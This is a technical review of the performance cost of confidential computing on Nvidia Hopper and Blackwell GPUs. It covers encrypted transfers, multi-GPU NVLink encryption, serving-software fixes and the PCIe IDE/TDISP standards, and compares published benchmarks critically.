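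CC mode also lowered the load at which the service reached full capacity. With CC mode on, Qwen's throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests, when it was completing 0.84 requests per second. With CC mode off, throughput kept rising until about 40 simultaneous requests and reached 1.01 per second. At 32 requests, the median wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds with CC mode on and 2.9 seconds with it off, a sevenfold difference, but only the machine with CC mode on was full at that load. At 40 and 50 requests, when both machines were full, the difference was 9.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity for a similar service and then testing with real traffic.

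### Swapping models and running out of memory

The performance overhead of confidential computing rises quickly when a service has to keep reloading the GPU's memory. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) served three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from one H100, keeping only one loaded at a time. Requests for all three arrived over 20 minutes, and the software grouped them into batches and swapped models as needed. A company might run a machine this way to process invoices or expense reports, which don't need an immediate answer.

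Throughput was 45–70% higher without CC mode, so turning it on reduced throughput by 31–41%. With a limit of 40 seconds per request, the machine met the deadline for about 70% of requests without CC mode and 50% with it. Once loaded, models answered requests at the same rate in both modes, so nearly all the difference came from loading them. Even without CC mode, the GPU spent less than half its time answering requests, which made this workload unusually sensitive to slower loading.

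A single model can cause the same problem if its working data outgrows the GPU's memory. Language models store intermediate results for the text so far in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. The cache grows with the number and length of conversations. When it fills the GPU's memory, the serving software can move part of it to main memory and fetch it back later. Tan and colleagues tested this with OPT-30B, which fits on an H100 with some memory to spare. CC mode made little difference at low request rates, but once requests built up and swapping began, it cut the number of requests the system could serve by up to 52.8%. A test under light load can therefore greatly understate the slowdown.

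The effect of CC mode on single-GPU training varies in a similar way. Yang and colleagues trained six image-recognition networks on small pictures, and CC mode cut throughput by an average of 24% with 64 pictures per batch and 7.3% with 1,024. Fine-tuning a large language model slows down more if the model does not fit in memory. Tan and colleagues measured a loss of 14% for a 13-billion-parameter model and 36.2% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

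The worst slowdowns on real hardware come from unified virtual memory, which lets a GPU program use data in main memory as if it were in GPU memory. When the program accesses data that is not in GPU memory, the GPU stops and requests the missing pages from the driver. In CC mode, the driver must also encrypt each 4 KB page it sends. Yang and colleagues found that kernels using encrypted paging took 189 times as long on average as the same kernels running without protection on data already in GPU memory.

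That figure overstates the slowdown from encryption, because paging made the kernels 5.3 times slower even without CC mode. Encryption accounts for the remaining factor of about 36. That is still far too large a slowdown for most uses, but a developer can often avoid it by having the program copy its data in large blocks before the kernels start.

### Training on several GPUs

The figure of more than 40 times comes from *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In data-parallel training, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. After each step, the GPUs average their gradients, the adjustments each has calculated for the weights. With four GPUs and encrypted traffic between them, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL.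 With eight GPUs, the average rose to 16 times and the figure for GPT-2 XL to 81.8.

Lee and colleagues ran their own encryption programs on the GPUs instead of measuring Nvidia's protection, because Nvidia had not released drivers that would encrypt traffic between GPUs. They checked the method against real CC mode on one H100, and the running times for the language models agreed to within 1.3% on average. But a single GPU has no traffic to other GPUs, so this test could not check the encryption that caused the slowdown. Dedicated encryption hardware might do the same job much faster. The blog post *GPU Confidential Computing* nevertheless presents the 41-fold slowdown as a measured cost of the same hardware that Zhu and colleagues tested.

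The emulation is still useful for showing how the cost grows. The GPUs average their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With *n* GPUs, each exchange takes 2(*n* − 1) steps, and at every step each GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another. A training step with *k* exchanges therefore requires

*4k(n − 1)*

encryptions and decryptions on each GPU. On four GPUs, that comes to 60 for ResNet-50, an image model with 5 exchanges, and 1,704 for GPT-2 XL, which has 142.

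Training software makes many small exchanges so that it can send each piece as soon as it is ready, while the GPU calculates the next. For GPT-2 XL without confidential computing, these exchanges took at most 2.6% of the running time. With encryption, the fixed overhead of each exchange outweighs the benefit of starting early. When Lee and colleagues grouped the gradients into 9 large transfers instead of 145 smaller ones, the slowdown for GPT-2 XL on four GPUs fell to 3.03 times.

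Their set-up also made the overhead especially high for GPT-2 XL, because memory limits allowed only one training example per GPU at each step. The amount of gradient data depends on the size of the model, not the number of examples, so a larger batch would have allowed more computation for the same amount of encryption. The overhead also depends on how the training is divided between GPUs. Protection added only 21% on two GPUs when the weights were split between them instead of copied to each.

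A tenant with real H100s can use Protected PCIe mode, which avoids the slowdown by leaving traffic between the GPUs unencrypted, or connect several confidential VMs with one GPU each. Chrapek and colleagues note that the second option sends all traffic through the CPUs, at about 3 GB per second instead of 40. Large-scale training on Hopper therefore loses either some protection or most of its communication speed.

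### Encrypting data out of order

Moving data is slower partly because of the encryption counter. The counter advances with every transfer, so the driver cannot safely encrypt a block in advance unless it can determine how many other transfers will come first.

PipeLLM, a system built by Tan and colleagues, tries to predict which blocks of data the GPU will need and encrypts them early with the counter values it expects. This is possible because language-model software tends to fetch data in a regular order, such as one layer after another. If PipeLLM has encrypted a block for counter value 12 but the GPU needs it when the counter is at 10, PipeLLM can send two small dummy transfers to move the counter forward. If the counter has already passed 12, it has to discard the encrypted block and encrypt the data again. On an H100, with models from 13 to 175 billion parameters, PipeLLM reduced the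 throughput loss from as much as 88.2% to less than 19.6%. It needs no change to the hardware or serving software, but it works well only if the program's behaviour is predictable.

Yang and Jog's LÆGIS, presented at the ISCA conference in 2026, removes the need to guess the order. It targets encrypted paging, where the driver encrypts pages at only 1.3 GB per second. On a real H100, they found that the driver's paging thread was idle 87% of the time on average, waiting for the GPU to request more pages. The thread could have encrypted pages during these gaps if it had been able to determine which counter values to use.

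LÆGIS gives every 2 MB block of memory its own counter value, so that blocks no longer share one sequence:

1. The processor and GPU each store a table with one entry per block. An entry contains a 19-bit number identifying the block and a 77-bit value that starts at random. Together they make up the 96-bit number that AES-GCM needs.
2. While the driver would otherwise be idle, it picks blocks that the GPU seems likely to request and encrypts their pages, using each block's own entry.
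3. When the GPU asks for a page, the driver sends the encrypted copy along with the block's number. If it has not prepared that page, it encrypts it then.
4. The GPU looks up the matching entry in its own table, checks the page and decrypts it.
5. Once the whole block has moved, both sides advance its value, so that they never use the same one for the block's next transfer.

A wrong guess about which page comes next now wastes little work, because the encrypted page stays valid until the GPU requests it. The GPU's table takes up 8 MB per stack of memory chips and needs no encryption, because CC mode treats memory inside the GPU's package as safe. LÆGIS depends on that assumption, so an attacker who could alter this memory could also alter the counters.

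Across 16 programs, LÆGIS ran 2.22 times as fast as ordinary encrypted paging on average, and 3.13 times as fast at best. When the driver also fetched more pages before they were needed, the average speedup rose to 2.74 times and the best to 5.05. Giving the processor a dedicated encryption engine without changing the counters produced a speedup of only 1.19 times. This supports Yang and Jog's view that waiting for the right moment to encrypt slows programs more than the encryption itself.

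These speedups come from a simulator that Yang and Jog supplied with timings from a real H100. The simulated GPU had only 8 GB of memory. Nvidia would have to change how its GPUs handle counters before anyone could use the design. The speedups are also measured against paging with CC mode already on. A program that runs twice as fast as it does with ordinary encrypted paging would still be much slower than one that keeps its data on the GPU.

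## Blackwell: encrypted links between GPUs and where the cost moved

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts the NVLink traffic that Protected PCIe mode leaves readable. Arithmetic inside the GPU still runs at nearly full speed. On a B300, a later and larger version of the B200, Yin and Wang measured big matrix multiplications at 99.8% of their normal speed in CC mode. But published losses for language model serving on Blackwell range from about 1% of throughput to more than half. Most of that variation comes from how the serving software submits work to the GPU and collects the results, and a smaller part comes from traffic between GPUs.

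### Up to eight GPUs in one confidential VM

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a Blackwell mode in which up to eight GPUs belong to one confidential VM and encrypt the data they exchange over NVLink. When their white paper came out in August 2025, customers could not use this mode yet. In release notes from the same month, Nvidia still allowed only one GPU per confidential VM and called the limit temporary. A user later confirmed in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver version 590. According to an answer in the same thread, NVLink has its own cryptographic hardware, which runs at or near the speed of the link. For PCIe transfers, the processor still encrypts in software and copies the data through a bounce buffer.

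Protected PCIe requires an operator to give all eight GPUs to one tenant, but Blackwell does not. Yin and Wang found that a B300 server could be divided into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs, and that each change took 10 to 20 seconds. They ran two tenants side by side with two GPUs each, and each tenant saw only its own pair. Data moved between the GPUs of a pair at 510 GB per second, about 45 times as fast as one program could copy data from the processor to a GPU. A software bug stopped Yin and Wang from running a workload on all eight GPUs.

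The new arrangement has a gap in attestation. The operator runs a program called Fabric Manager, which sets up the groups and programs the routes through the NVSwitches. The tenant can check its GPUs and confidential VM, but not which Fabric Manager is running or where the routes lead. Attestation covers the switches in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, but on Blackwell they are outside the trusted part of the machine, so the tenant depends on encryption to protect traffic through them. A hostile operator could presumably drop or misdirect that traffic but not read it.

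If NVLink encryption doesn't add tags like those on PCIe, the operator could also alter the traffic unnoticed. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that AES-GCM, which does add them, covers every path in and out of the GPU. But they say this of Hopper and Blackwell together, and elsewhere in the paper they say Hopper's NVLink traffic is unencrypted. A regulator would need a clearer answer from Nvidia before relying on an eight-GPU Blackwell machine.

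### Is the GPU's memory encrypted?

Nvidia's documents do not support the claim that the B200 also keeps data encrypted in GPU memory. Some descriptions of Blackwell make this claim, including *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the source of the most detailed measurements on the B200. Nvidia's white paper places the encryption engines on the paths into and out of the GPU. It mentions keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", but that wording could also describe keys for data moving between the two.

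The release notes are more informative. They mention encrypted traffic to external memory chips in the entry for the RTX PRO 6000, but not in the entry for the B200, which describes the same mode.

Yin and Wang say that a firewall rather than encryption protects the B300's memory, but the study they cite for this examined an H100. Their own measurements are mostly consistent with the claim. The exception is a test that streamed a gigabyte through the B300's memory and ran 9% slower in CC mode, a slowdown they do not explain. The B200 and B300 most likely leave their memory unencrypted, as the H100 does.

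### Paired runs on eight B200s

Asad and Grunseid used one server with two Intel processors and eight B200s. They ran each workload twice with the same disks and GPUs, changing only the GPU's CC setting and whether the virtual machine was an Intel TDX confidential VM. Asad, Grunseid and Daniyal Khan, whom the August 2026 version of the paper lists as first author, all work at Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing.

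| Workload | Cost of CC mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, Qwen3-8B, unpatched software | 34–39% less output |
| One GPU, Nemotron 120B, which cannot prepare steps ahead | 2–3% less output |
| One GPU, Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | under 1% less output in the main test |
| Four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, patched software | 1.5% less output |
| Eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, patched software | 2.8–3.6% less output |
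| Eight-GPU training, 41-billion-parameter dense model, bf16 | 13% longer steps |
| Eight-GPU training, mixture-of-experts model | 11% longer steps |
| Eight-GPU training, the dense model in FP8 | 24% longer steps |

bf16 and FP8 are 16-bit and 8-bit number formats. The MiniMax figures are for 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers, with 32 requests at a time. The paper's summary of "about 1–3%" for inference is fair for that kind of work on patched software. The first row is closer to what a tenant would have got by installing the standard software and turning on CC mode.

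Asad and Grunseid attribute the losses to two fixed delays, one for each kernel submission and one for each byte that GPUs exchange. The measurements support both, but they also suggest a third delay for each exchange between GPUs, whatever its size.

### What one submission costs

Asad and Grunseid timed kernel submissions with a small program that contained no serving software. On one B200, a submission took 3.45 microseconds with CC mode off and 15.7 with it on. Waiting for the GPU to finish took nearly the same time in both modes.

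Twelve microseconds matter because a language model goes through all its layers for every token it produces, and each layer needs several kernels. Suppose one such step takes time *T* without CC mode, and the processor makes *N* submissions during it, each of which takes *c* longer in CC mode. If nothing hides the delay, then

*share of throughput lost = Nc / (T + Nc)*

The paper's example is Qwen3.5-9B on one B200, running in vLLM with eight conversations at once, so each step yields eight tokens. With CC mode off, the machine produced 1,772 tokens per second, so a step took 8 / 1,772 seconds, or 4.5 milliseconds. With CC mode on, a step took 6.8 milliseconds, which is 50% longer, so throughput fell by a third to 1,179 tokens per second. Asad and Grunseid put the number of submissions at about 185 per step, and 185 × 12.25 microseconds is 2.3 milliseconds, which is the whole difference in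 step time.

That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper does not show a separate count of the 185 submissions and partly works backwards to that number from the measured delay. The formula also does worse on another of the paper's tests, an artificial model with 181 submissions per step, where it predicts 2.2 extra milliseconds and the measured figure was 3.7. So 12 microseconds is a reasonable estimate of the minimum extra delay per submission, as the paper advises, and some submissions add more.

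The remedy is a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the processor starts with one submission. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the artificial model's whole step as one graph, the times changed as follows:

| | CC mode off | CC mode on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate submissions | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 2.41 |
| One CUDA graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 1.04 |

The graph made this program's step almost two and a half times as fast in CC mode, but saved only 5% without CC mode.

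Real serving software gets only part of this benefit. vLLM already uses CUDA graphs by default, but it breaks the recording at every attention layer, which leaves the 185 submissions in the example. With graphs turned off, CC mode cut the same model's output from 246 tokens per second to 127. Recording longer stretches would help further, and is among the changes Nvidia has contributed to SGLang, another open-source serving program.

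Submissions take longer when several GPUs share a confidential VM. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds in the eight-GPU configuration and concluded that the time grows with the size of the group. But Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that the main increase on B300s came between one GPU and two, when the multi-GPU mode comes into use and the overhead roughly doubled. Hopper showed no such jump. Most of the extra time on Blackwell came from set-up before the encryption. Verma and Drean could not find out what the GPU was doing during this set-up, but they expect Nvidia to be able to fix the delay.

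### A small copy that stalls the GPU

After each step, the serving software must read the new tokens back from the GPU, about 512 bytes for 128 conversations. Normally it prepares the next step during the copy. In CC mode the copy blocks the software, as on the H100, so the GPU sits idle after each step.

This is the main reason for the 34–39% loss in the table. Asad and Grunseid served Qwen3-8B with unmodified SGLang. With 64 requests at a time, output fell from 11,137 tokens per second to 6,805. The GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and it drew 543 watts instead of 687. The loss grew from 34.4% with 16 requests to 38.9% with 64, although a fixed delay per step should matter less as steps get longer.

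Nemotron lost only 2–3% because SGLang waits for the copy in both modes when running it. In this type of model, each step depends on the previous one in a way that stops SGLang from preparing ahead.

The fix is to give the copy to a separate thread. That thread still blocks, but the scheduler can start the next step. On a single GPU, this cut the time per token from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, about what it was without CC mode. The "under 1%" result comes from a much larger model than the 34–39% result. The larger model has 72 billion parameters, so its steps take longer, which would hide some of the delay even without the patch. With the patch, it still lost up to 6.5% on certain combinations of long prompts and long answers.

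Yin and Wang arrived at the same remedy with vLLM on a single B300. They served a 27-billion-parameter model to 128 users at once:

| vLLM setting | CC mode off | CC mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares the next step early (default) | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s |
| Waits for each step to finish | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

Preparing early improves performance on an ordinary machine but reduces it in CC mode, where turning it off recovers 57% of the loss. With early preparation off on both machines, CC mode is about 1% slower. The more relevant comparison for a buyer is between CC mode's 4,104 and the ordinary machine's best result of 4,522, a loss of 9%.

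Yin and Wang also tried moving the copy to a separate thread. With 512 users, this raised throughput in CC mode from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, against 6,020 without CC mode. That closed about half of the gap. The paper describes it as recovering up to 92% of the gap, but 92% is the patched speed as a share of the speed without CC mode. Yin and Wang had to return the machine before they could repeat the run.

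The two papers disagree about the cause of the delay. Yin and Wang reject submission overhead as an explanation and attribute almost all of the delay to small copies to the GPU, which took 1,389 microseconds each instead of 32. But rewriting the code to make fewer of these copies, or to reuse their memory, hardly changed the time per token. Only changing the schedule helped. The copies may have been slow mainly because they were queuing behind other transfers.

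Their case against submission overhead rests partly on a test that chained 96,000 matrix multiplications into one CUDA graph. The graph needs only one submission, so the test reveals little about the delay from many. Asad and Grunseid timed submissions directly and found that they took about 4.5 times as long in CC mode, while Verma and Drean measured 3.5 times as long. In a July 2026 blog post, *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, NVIDIA also calls submission delay "often the larger factor" in inference.

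Both slowdowns are probably real, but they matter in different conditions. With 128 users, a step on the B300 took more than 20 milliseconds, long enough for the processor to submit work well ahead and hide the submission delay. With eight conversations, a step took 4.5 milliseconds, which leaves the processor much less time to do this. A developer whose customers want quick answers one at a time should therefore worry most about the submission delay, while one who fills large batches should first check how the software reads its tokens back.

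### Traffic between the GPUs

Better scheduling cannot remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption slowed large direct copies between four B200s by 11–18%. They also timed two operations that AI software uses constantly. An all-reduce adds up partial sums from every GPU and gives each GPU the total. In an all-to-all, each GPU sends different data to each of the others. All-reduce fell from 185 to 156 GB per second and all-to-all from 149 to 130. Those are drops of 16% and 13%, though the paper gives both as 10%.

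Small messages slowed down more. A short write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Asad and Grunseid attribute this to encryption, but Verma and Drean's comparison of generations makes that unlikely. They measured an extra 10–15 microseconds per exchange on B300s and 9–13 on H200s. The H200 is a Hopper GPU, and Hopper does not encrypt NVLink, so most of the delay must come from something else. Verma and Drean suspect a set-up step in Nvidia's firmware, which outsiders cannot inspect.

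This overhead depends on how the tenant's model is divided among the GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across the GPUs, so every GPU computes part of every result and an all-reduce adds the parts together, typically twice per layer. Expert parallelism, used for mixture-of-experts models, puts different experts on different GPUs and sends each token only to the experts that will handle it. It is often combined with data parallelism for the attention layers, where each GPU handles its own conversations, so those layers need no all-reduce.

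Tensor parallelism produces the most traffic while the model processes the prompt. A prompt of 1,024 tokens goes through the layers all at once, so the all-reduce carries 1,024 times as much data as it does for a single new token. While the model generates its answer, each exchange is small and takes up little of the step. On eight GPUs with a 1,024-token prompt, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its throughput when answers were 256 tokens long, 10.1% at 512, 7.0% at 1,024 and 1.1% at 2,048. The last figure is from a single run, and repeated runs at the same setting gave about 3%. A service that takes in long documents and replies with one word would therefore lose a much larger share of its throughput than a chatbot.

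To compare ways of dividing a model, Asad and Grunseid varied the length of the prompt and kept answers at 256 tokens:

| Prompt length | MiniMax-M2.7, attention split across two GPUs | Qwen3.5-397B, attention not split |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 tokens | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 tokens | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32,000 tokens | 14.5% | 1.9% |

The trends run in opposite directions, as the explanation predicts, but the columns differ in more than the division of work, contrary to what the paper says. The first model ran on four GPUs and uses 6 billion parameters per token. The second ran on eight and uses 17 billion, so it does more arithmetic and the same delay takes up a smaller share of its total time. Answer length also affects the loss more than the table shows. With answers of 2,048 tokens, MiniMax showed no measurable loss on 32,000-token prompts even when split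 across all eight GPUs.

Better evidence for avoiding tensor parallelism comes from splitting the same model across different numbers of GPUs. With confidential computing on, MiniMax lost about 3% of its performance across eight GPUs and 1.5% across four, and the four GPUs still produced 94% as many tokens as the eight. Verma and Drean saw the same pattern with Kimi K2.6, a larger model, on B300s with unmodified vLLM. Kimi kept 59% of its normal speed on four GPUs and 46% on eight when handling one request at a time, and 73% and 68% when handling 128. A developer with eight GPUs would often do better to run two copies of a model on four GPUs each, if the model fits on four.

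CC mode on Blackwell also disables multicast, the feature that lets NVSwitches take part in an all-reduce. Normally the switch can add up the GPUs' partial results and send back the total, which saves traffic and GPU time. A switch outside the trusted part of the machine receives only ciphertext, which it cannot add up, so the GPUs have to exchange the partial results and add them up themselves. Some fast kernels that use multicast for only part of their work also stop running, and Nvidia patched SGLang so that one of them can run without multicast.

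Verma and Drean suggest this is one reason CC mode has a higher performance overhead on Blackwell than on Hopper. That is doubtful, because Nvidia (2025) lists the multicast functions as unsupported in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode too in its operations guide.

### Training

Training exchanges large amounts of data between GPUs at every step, so patches to serving software do not help. Asad and Grunseid measured step times for a dense model with 41 billion parameters, split across eight B200s by tensor parallelism, at 13.95 seconds without CC mode and 15.8 with it. For a mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters, split by expert parallelism, CC mode raised the step time from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds.

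They attribute the whole difference to encrypted communication, but that is hard to reconcile with their own bandwidth figures. In CC mode, an all-reduce takes 185 / 156 = 1.19 times as long. For this slowdown alone to make the dense model's step 13% longer, the GPUs would have to spend about 70% of the step communicating, without doing any arithmetic at the same time. The fixed delay on each exchange and the loss of multicast probably explain some of the discrepancy.

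In Asad and Grunseid's runs, FP8 took 14.5 seconds per step without CC mode and 18.0 with it. It was slower than bf16 in both modes, so there was no reason to choose it for this model. This also contradicts the paper's explanation of the FP8 result, which is that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step, so the same communication takes up a larger share of it. CC mode added 3.5 seconds to the FP8 step and only 1.85 to the bf16 step, so it must have slowed something that FP8 does and bf16 does not. The version of FP8 in these runs tracks the largest values in each matrix, which requires extra kernels and small exchanges between GPUs. CC mode slows both, but nobody has tested whether they account for the difference.

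Verma and Drean measured larger losses in fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training. With Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s, throughput fell by 21% when they updated all the weights and by 30% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA needs less arithmetic per step but nearly as many submissions and exchanges, so the delays take up a larger share of each step.

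### Who measured what

In the July 2026 blog post, Nvidia reported its own tests of Qwen3.5-397B, served on a B300 system with a patched version of SGLang and 4 to 256 requests at a time. Confidential computing reduced throughput by 2.0–7.5% with prompts of 1,024 tokens and by 1.0–3.6% with prompts of 8,192. Nvidia claims 98% of normal performance in the post's subtitle, but only two of the fourteen settings reached that level. Nvidia also measured the wait for the first token, which would show how much confidential computing slows the reading of a prompt, but left it out of the table. The unprotected runs did not use an SGLang option for sharing memory between GPUs that might have made them faster.

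The four sets of serving results on Blackwell differ far more by software than by chip:

| Source | GPUs | Software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | four or eight B200s | SGLang, patched | 1.5–3.6% |
| Nvidia | B300 system | SGLang, patched | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | one B300 | vLLM, standard | 13–28% |
| Verma and Drean | eight B300s | vLLM, standard | 30–57% |

The rows also differ in model and load, so they can't be read as a ranking. The first covers only MiniMax at one typical load. The third leaves out a service that received about one request per second and lost only 1.1% because its GPU was idle much of the time. The last covers Kimi K2.6 with 1 to 128 requests, and every overhead described so far is worst when there are few requests on many GPUs. Verma and Drean also tested serving software that Nvidia had adapted for CC mode, which reduced the added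 delay per token to as little as 1%.

Unpatched software loses a larger share of its performance to confidential computing on faster chips. Yin and Wang ran the same workload on two Blackwell machines and measured a loss of about 10% on the slower RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the B300. The B300 finished the GPU's part of each step sooner, but the delays around it did not shrink, so they took up more of the total time. This is also partly why standard software tends to lose more on Blackwell than on the H100.

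Every figure in the table comes from a company that sells confidential computing. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which runs a confidential AI platform, according to Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). The server maker Supermicro lent them the hardware. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which serves models from inside TEEs. These commercial interests do not bias all the results in the same direction. Both companies published large performance losses, and both also have an interest in showing that expertise like theirs can reduce them. Most of the B300 results are single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

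*An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs* (Park and Thans, 2026), by a group at Virginia Tech and MIT, has the best independent measurements. The group tested two serving programs on machines with AMD and Intel processors. vLLM lost 1–13% of its throughput, depending on the model, and SGLang lost 3–66%. The paper's summary does not give the GPU generation, so these results cannot confirm the Blackwell figures. They do support the view that software matters most. But the program's name alone is a poor guide for buyers, since SGLang did worse than vLLM here and much better in the tests that used Nvidia's patches.

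### Copies, pinned memory and the network

Asad and Grunseid report two speeds for copying data from the processor to a B200 in CC mode, about 10 GB per second in one part of the paper and 3.5 in another, and don't explain the difference. Without CC mode, they report 51.6 GB per second. Yin and Wang report 11.26 GB per second on a B300, which supports the higher figure. The lower figure is close to the 3.03 GB per second that an H100 reached with an older encryption library, so an outdated library is one possible cause.

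Another is the kind of memory used. Programs often put data in pinned memory, which the operating system does not move, so that the GPU can fetch it directly. In CC mode the GPU cannot do that, so pinned memory loses its usual advantage. On a B300 in CC mode, Verma and Drean measured 4–11 GB per second from pinned memory and 15 from ordinary memory. Without CC mode the figures were 55.7 and 19.2. They could not explain why pinned memory had become slower than ordinary memory. A detail in Nvidia's operations guide may explain this. In Protected PCIe mode, the driver reports pinned memory as "managed", and managed memory moves between processor and GPU by encrypted paging, which was also the slowest route on the H100. If the 3.5 came from pinned memory and the 10 from ordinary memory, both figures could be right.

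The difference hardly affects the serving figures, because the weights stay on the GPU once loaded. It does affect how fast a service can start, though even then the link may not be the main cause of delay. In Yin and Wang's test, vLLM's standard loader took 287 seconds to load a 59-gigabyte model in CC mode, although the data would cross the link in about six seconds at the speed they measured. A loader that prepared several encrypted channels in advance took 8.4 seconds. They call this a 34-fold slowdown from CC mode, but they give no loading time without CC mode, so the figure only compares the two loaders.

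CC mode also blocks Nvidia's profiling tools and makes the GPU's usual timers unreliable, since precise timings could leak information about the workload. Serving software uses those timers at startup to choose the fastest version of each kernel, so with bad readings it can choose a slow one. Nvidia's patches switch to a different clock.

Blackwell's networking restriction has the widest consequences. In CC mode, Blackwell, like Hopper, blocks GPUDirect RDMA, the direct path between a network card and GPU memory. Data for a GPU in another server has to go through a bounce buffer to the first server's processor, across the network to the second server's processor, and through another bounce buffer to the second GPU. At about 10 GB per second, each bounce-buffer crossing takes about a tenth of a second per gigabyte, several times longer than without CC mode.

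Some large services process prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another, so they send the KV cache across the network for every request. Asad and Grunseid expect this to be much harder in CC mode but did not measure it. Training across many servers has the same problem at every step, because encrypted NVLink connects only the eight GPUs inside one machine. None of the four Blackwell studies tested a workload on more than one server, so the performance overhead of confidential training at frontier-model scale is unknown. Asad and Grunseid expect direct network transfers to return once both the GPU and the network card support TDISP, the protocol that would let a confidential VM give such devices access to its private memory.

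## TDISP and IDE: the PCIe standards meant to replace the bounce buffer

On the GPUs described so far, the driver encrypts data in software and leaves it in a bounce buffer, because the GPU cannot access a confidential VM's private memory. Two additions to the PCIe standard would make both steps unnecessary. With Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), hardware at each end of the link encrypts packets as they pass. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a confidential VM check a device and accept it into its trust boundary, after which the device can read and write the VM's private memory directly. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect this inline encryption to be faster than the bounce buffer because it needs no shared memory or extra copying, but they give no figures. By summer 2026, standard Linux could set up IDE on AMD processors but apparently did not yet let a VM accept a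 device.

### Why a faster link would not help

A 16-lane Gen5 PCIe link, the usual width for a GPU, can carry 64 GB per second in each direction before overheads. Each later generation doubles that. Asad and Grunseid copied data to a B200 at 51.6 GB per second with CC mode off and about 10 GB per second with it on, so in CC mode the link could have carried about five times as much data as the software supplied.

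Suppose the developer's model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, or 140 GB, which fits on one B200. The table shows estimated loading times for three generations of link, assuming that every link reaches 81% of its theoretical rate, as in the B200 test, and that inline encryption adds about 6% to the traffic.

| Link | Theoretical rate | No CC mode | Bounce buffer | Inline encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
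| Gen5 | 64 GB/s | 2.7 s | 14 s | 2.9 s |
| Gen6 | 128 GB/s | 1.4 s | 14 s | 1.4 s |
| Gen7 | 256 GB/s | 0.7 s | 14 s | 0.7 s |

The bounce-buffer time stays at 14 seconds because the processor can't encrypt any faster. This assumes the processor encrypts one part of the data while another crosses the link. If the two steps didn't overlap, a Gen6 link would save a little time, but loading would still take 12.6 seconds.

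More processor cores could share the encryption. At 10 GB per second each, about five cores would fill a Gen5 link, and a server with eight GPUs would need about forty. Each byte would still pass through main memory several times, whereas with inline encryption the GPU reads the original data once.

Saving 11 seconds per load makes little difference to a service that loads its model once a day. It would matter much more for the workloads that CC mode slowed most on the H100, such as swapping between models or moving the KV cache in and out of main memory.

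### How IDE protects a packet

PCIe devices communicate in packets. Each packet has a header with its type and destination address, and many also carry data. With IDE, the sending port encrypts the data with AES-GCM and adds a tag that covers both the data and the header. The receiving port checks the tag and decrypts the data. Once the connection is running, the ports do this without software.

Intel (2022) requires data to be protected against reading, tampering and replay, but information such as addresses only against tampering and replay. Most of each packet's header stays readable because switches need it for routing. An operator with a probe on the link could therefore see which addresses the GPU was using and how often.

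As with the bounce buffer, both ends keep a counter so that nobody can replay an old packet. PCIe lets some packets overtake others to keep a slow read from holding up a write, so a single counter for all traffic would not work. IDE therefore splits each encrypted connection, called a stream, into three sub-streams: one mostly for writes, one mostly for read requests and one for responses. Each sub-stream has its own key and counter in each direction.

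On an Intel machine, the keys get into place as follows:

1. The hypervisor asks for a stream between the device and the root port, which is the processor's end of the link.
2. The TDX module, the Intel software that manages confidential VMs, generates a fresh key for each sub-stream and direction.
3. The module puts the key in the root port. It also encrypts a copy inside an SPDM message, which the hypervisor delivers to the device without being able to read it.
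4. When the device has confirmed its keys, the module and the device switch the stream on.

Having the host's operating system generate the keys would be simpler, but then the operator would have them. Dan Williams, the Intel engineer who maintains Linux's code for these standards, explains in *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'* that the only reason to involve a trusted component is that a confidential VM can later use it to verify the device. He adds that only one of the processor architectures has a published way for an operating system to set these keys.

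### Getting through a switch

Servers often have PCIe switches between the processor and the GPUs. *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) describes the two kinds of stream that IDE offers to deal with them. A link stream connects two ports with nothing in between. If an attacker secretly inserts a switch, the ports fail to set up a secure connection. A selective stream can pass through switches, which forward the encrypted packets unchanged and never have the key, so a malicious switch could copy the ciphertext but not decrypt it.

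If a server used only link streams, a switch would have to decrypt each packet on arrival and re-encrypt it for the next link, so the tenant would have to trust the switch. Intel's design avoids this by using only selective streams. The switch still has to support IDE well enough to pass the packets on, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, so an operator with older switches might have to replace them.

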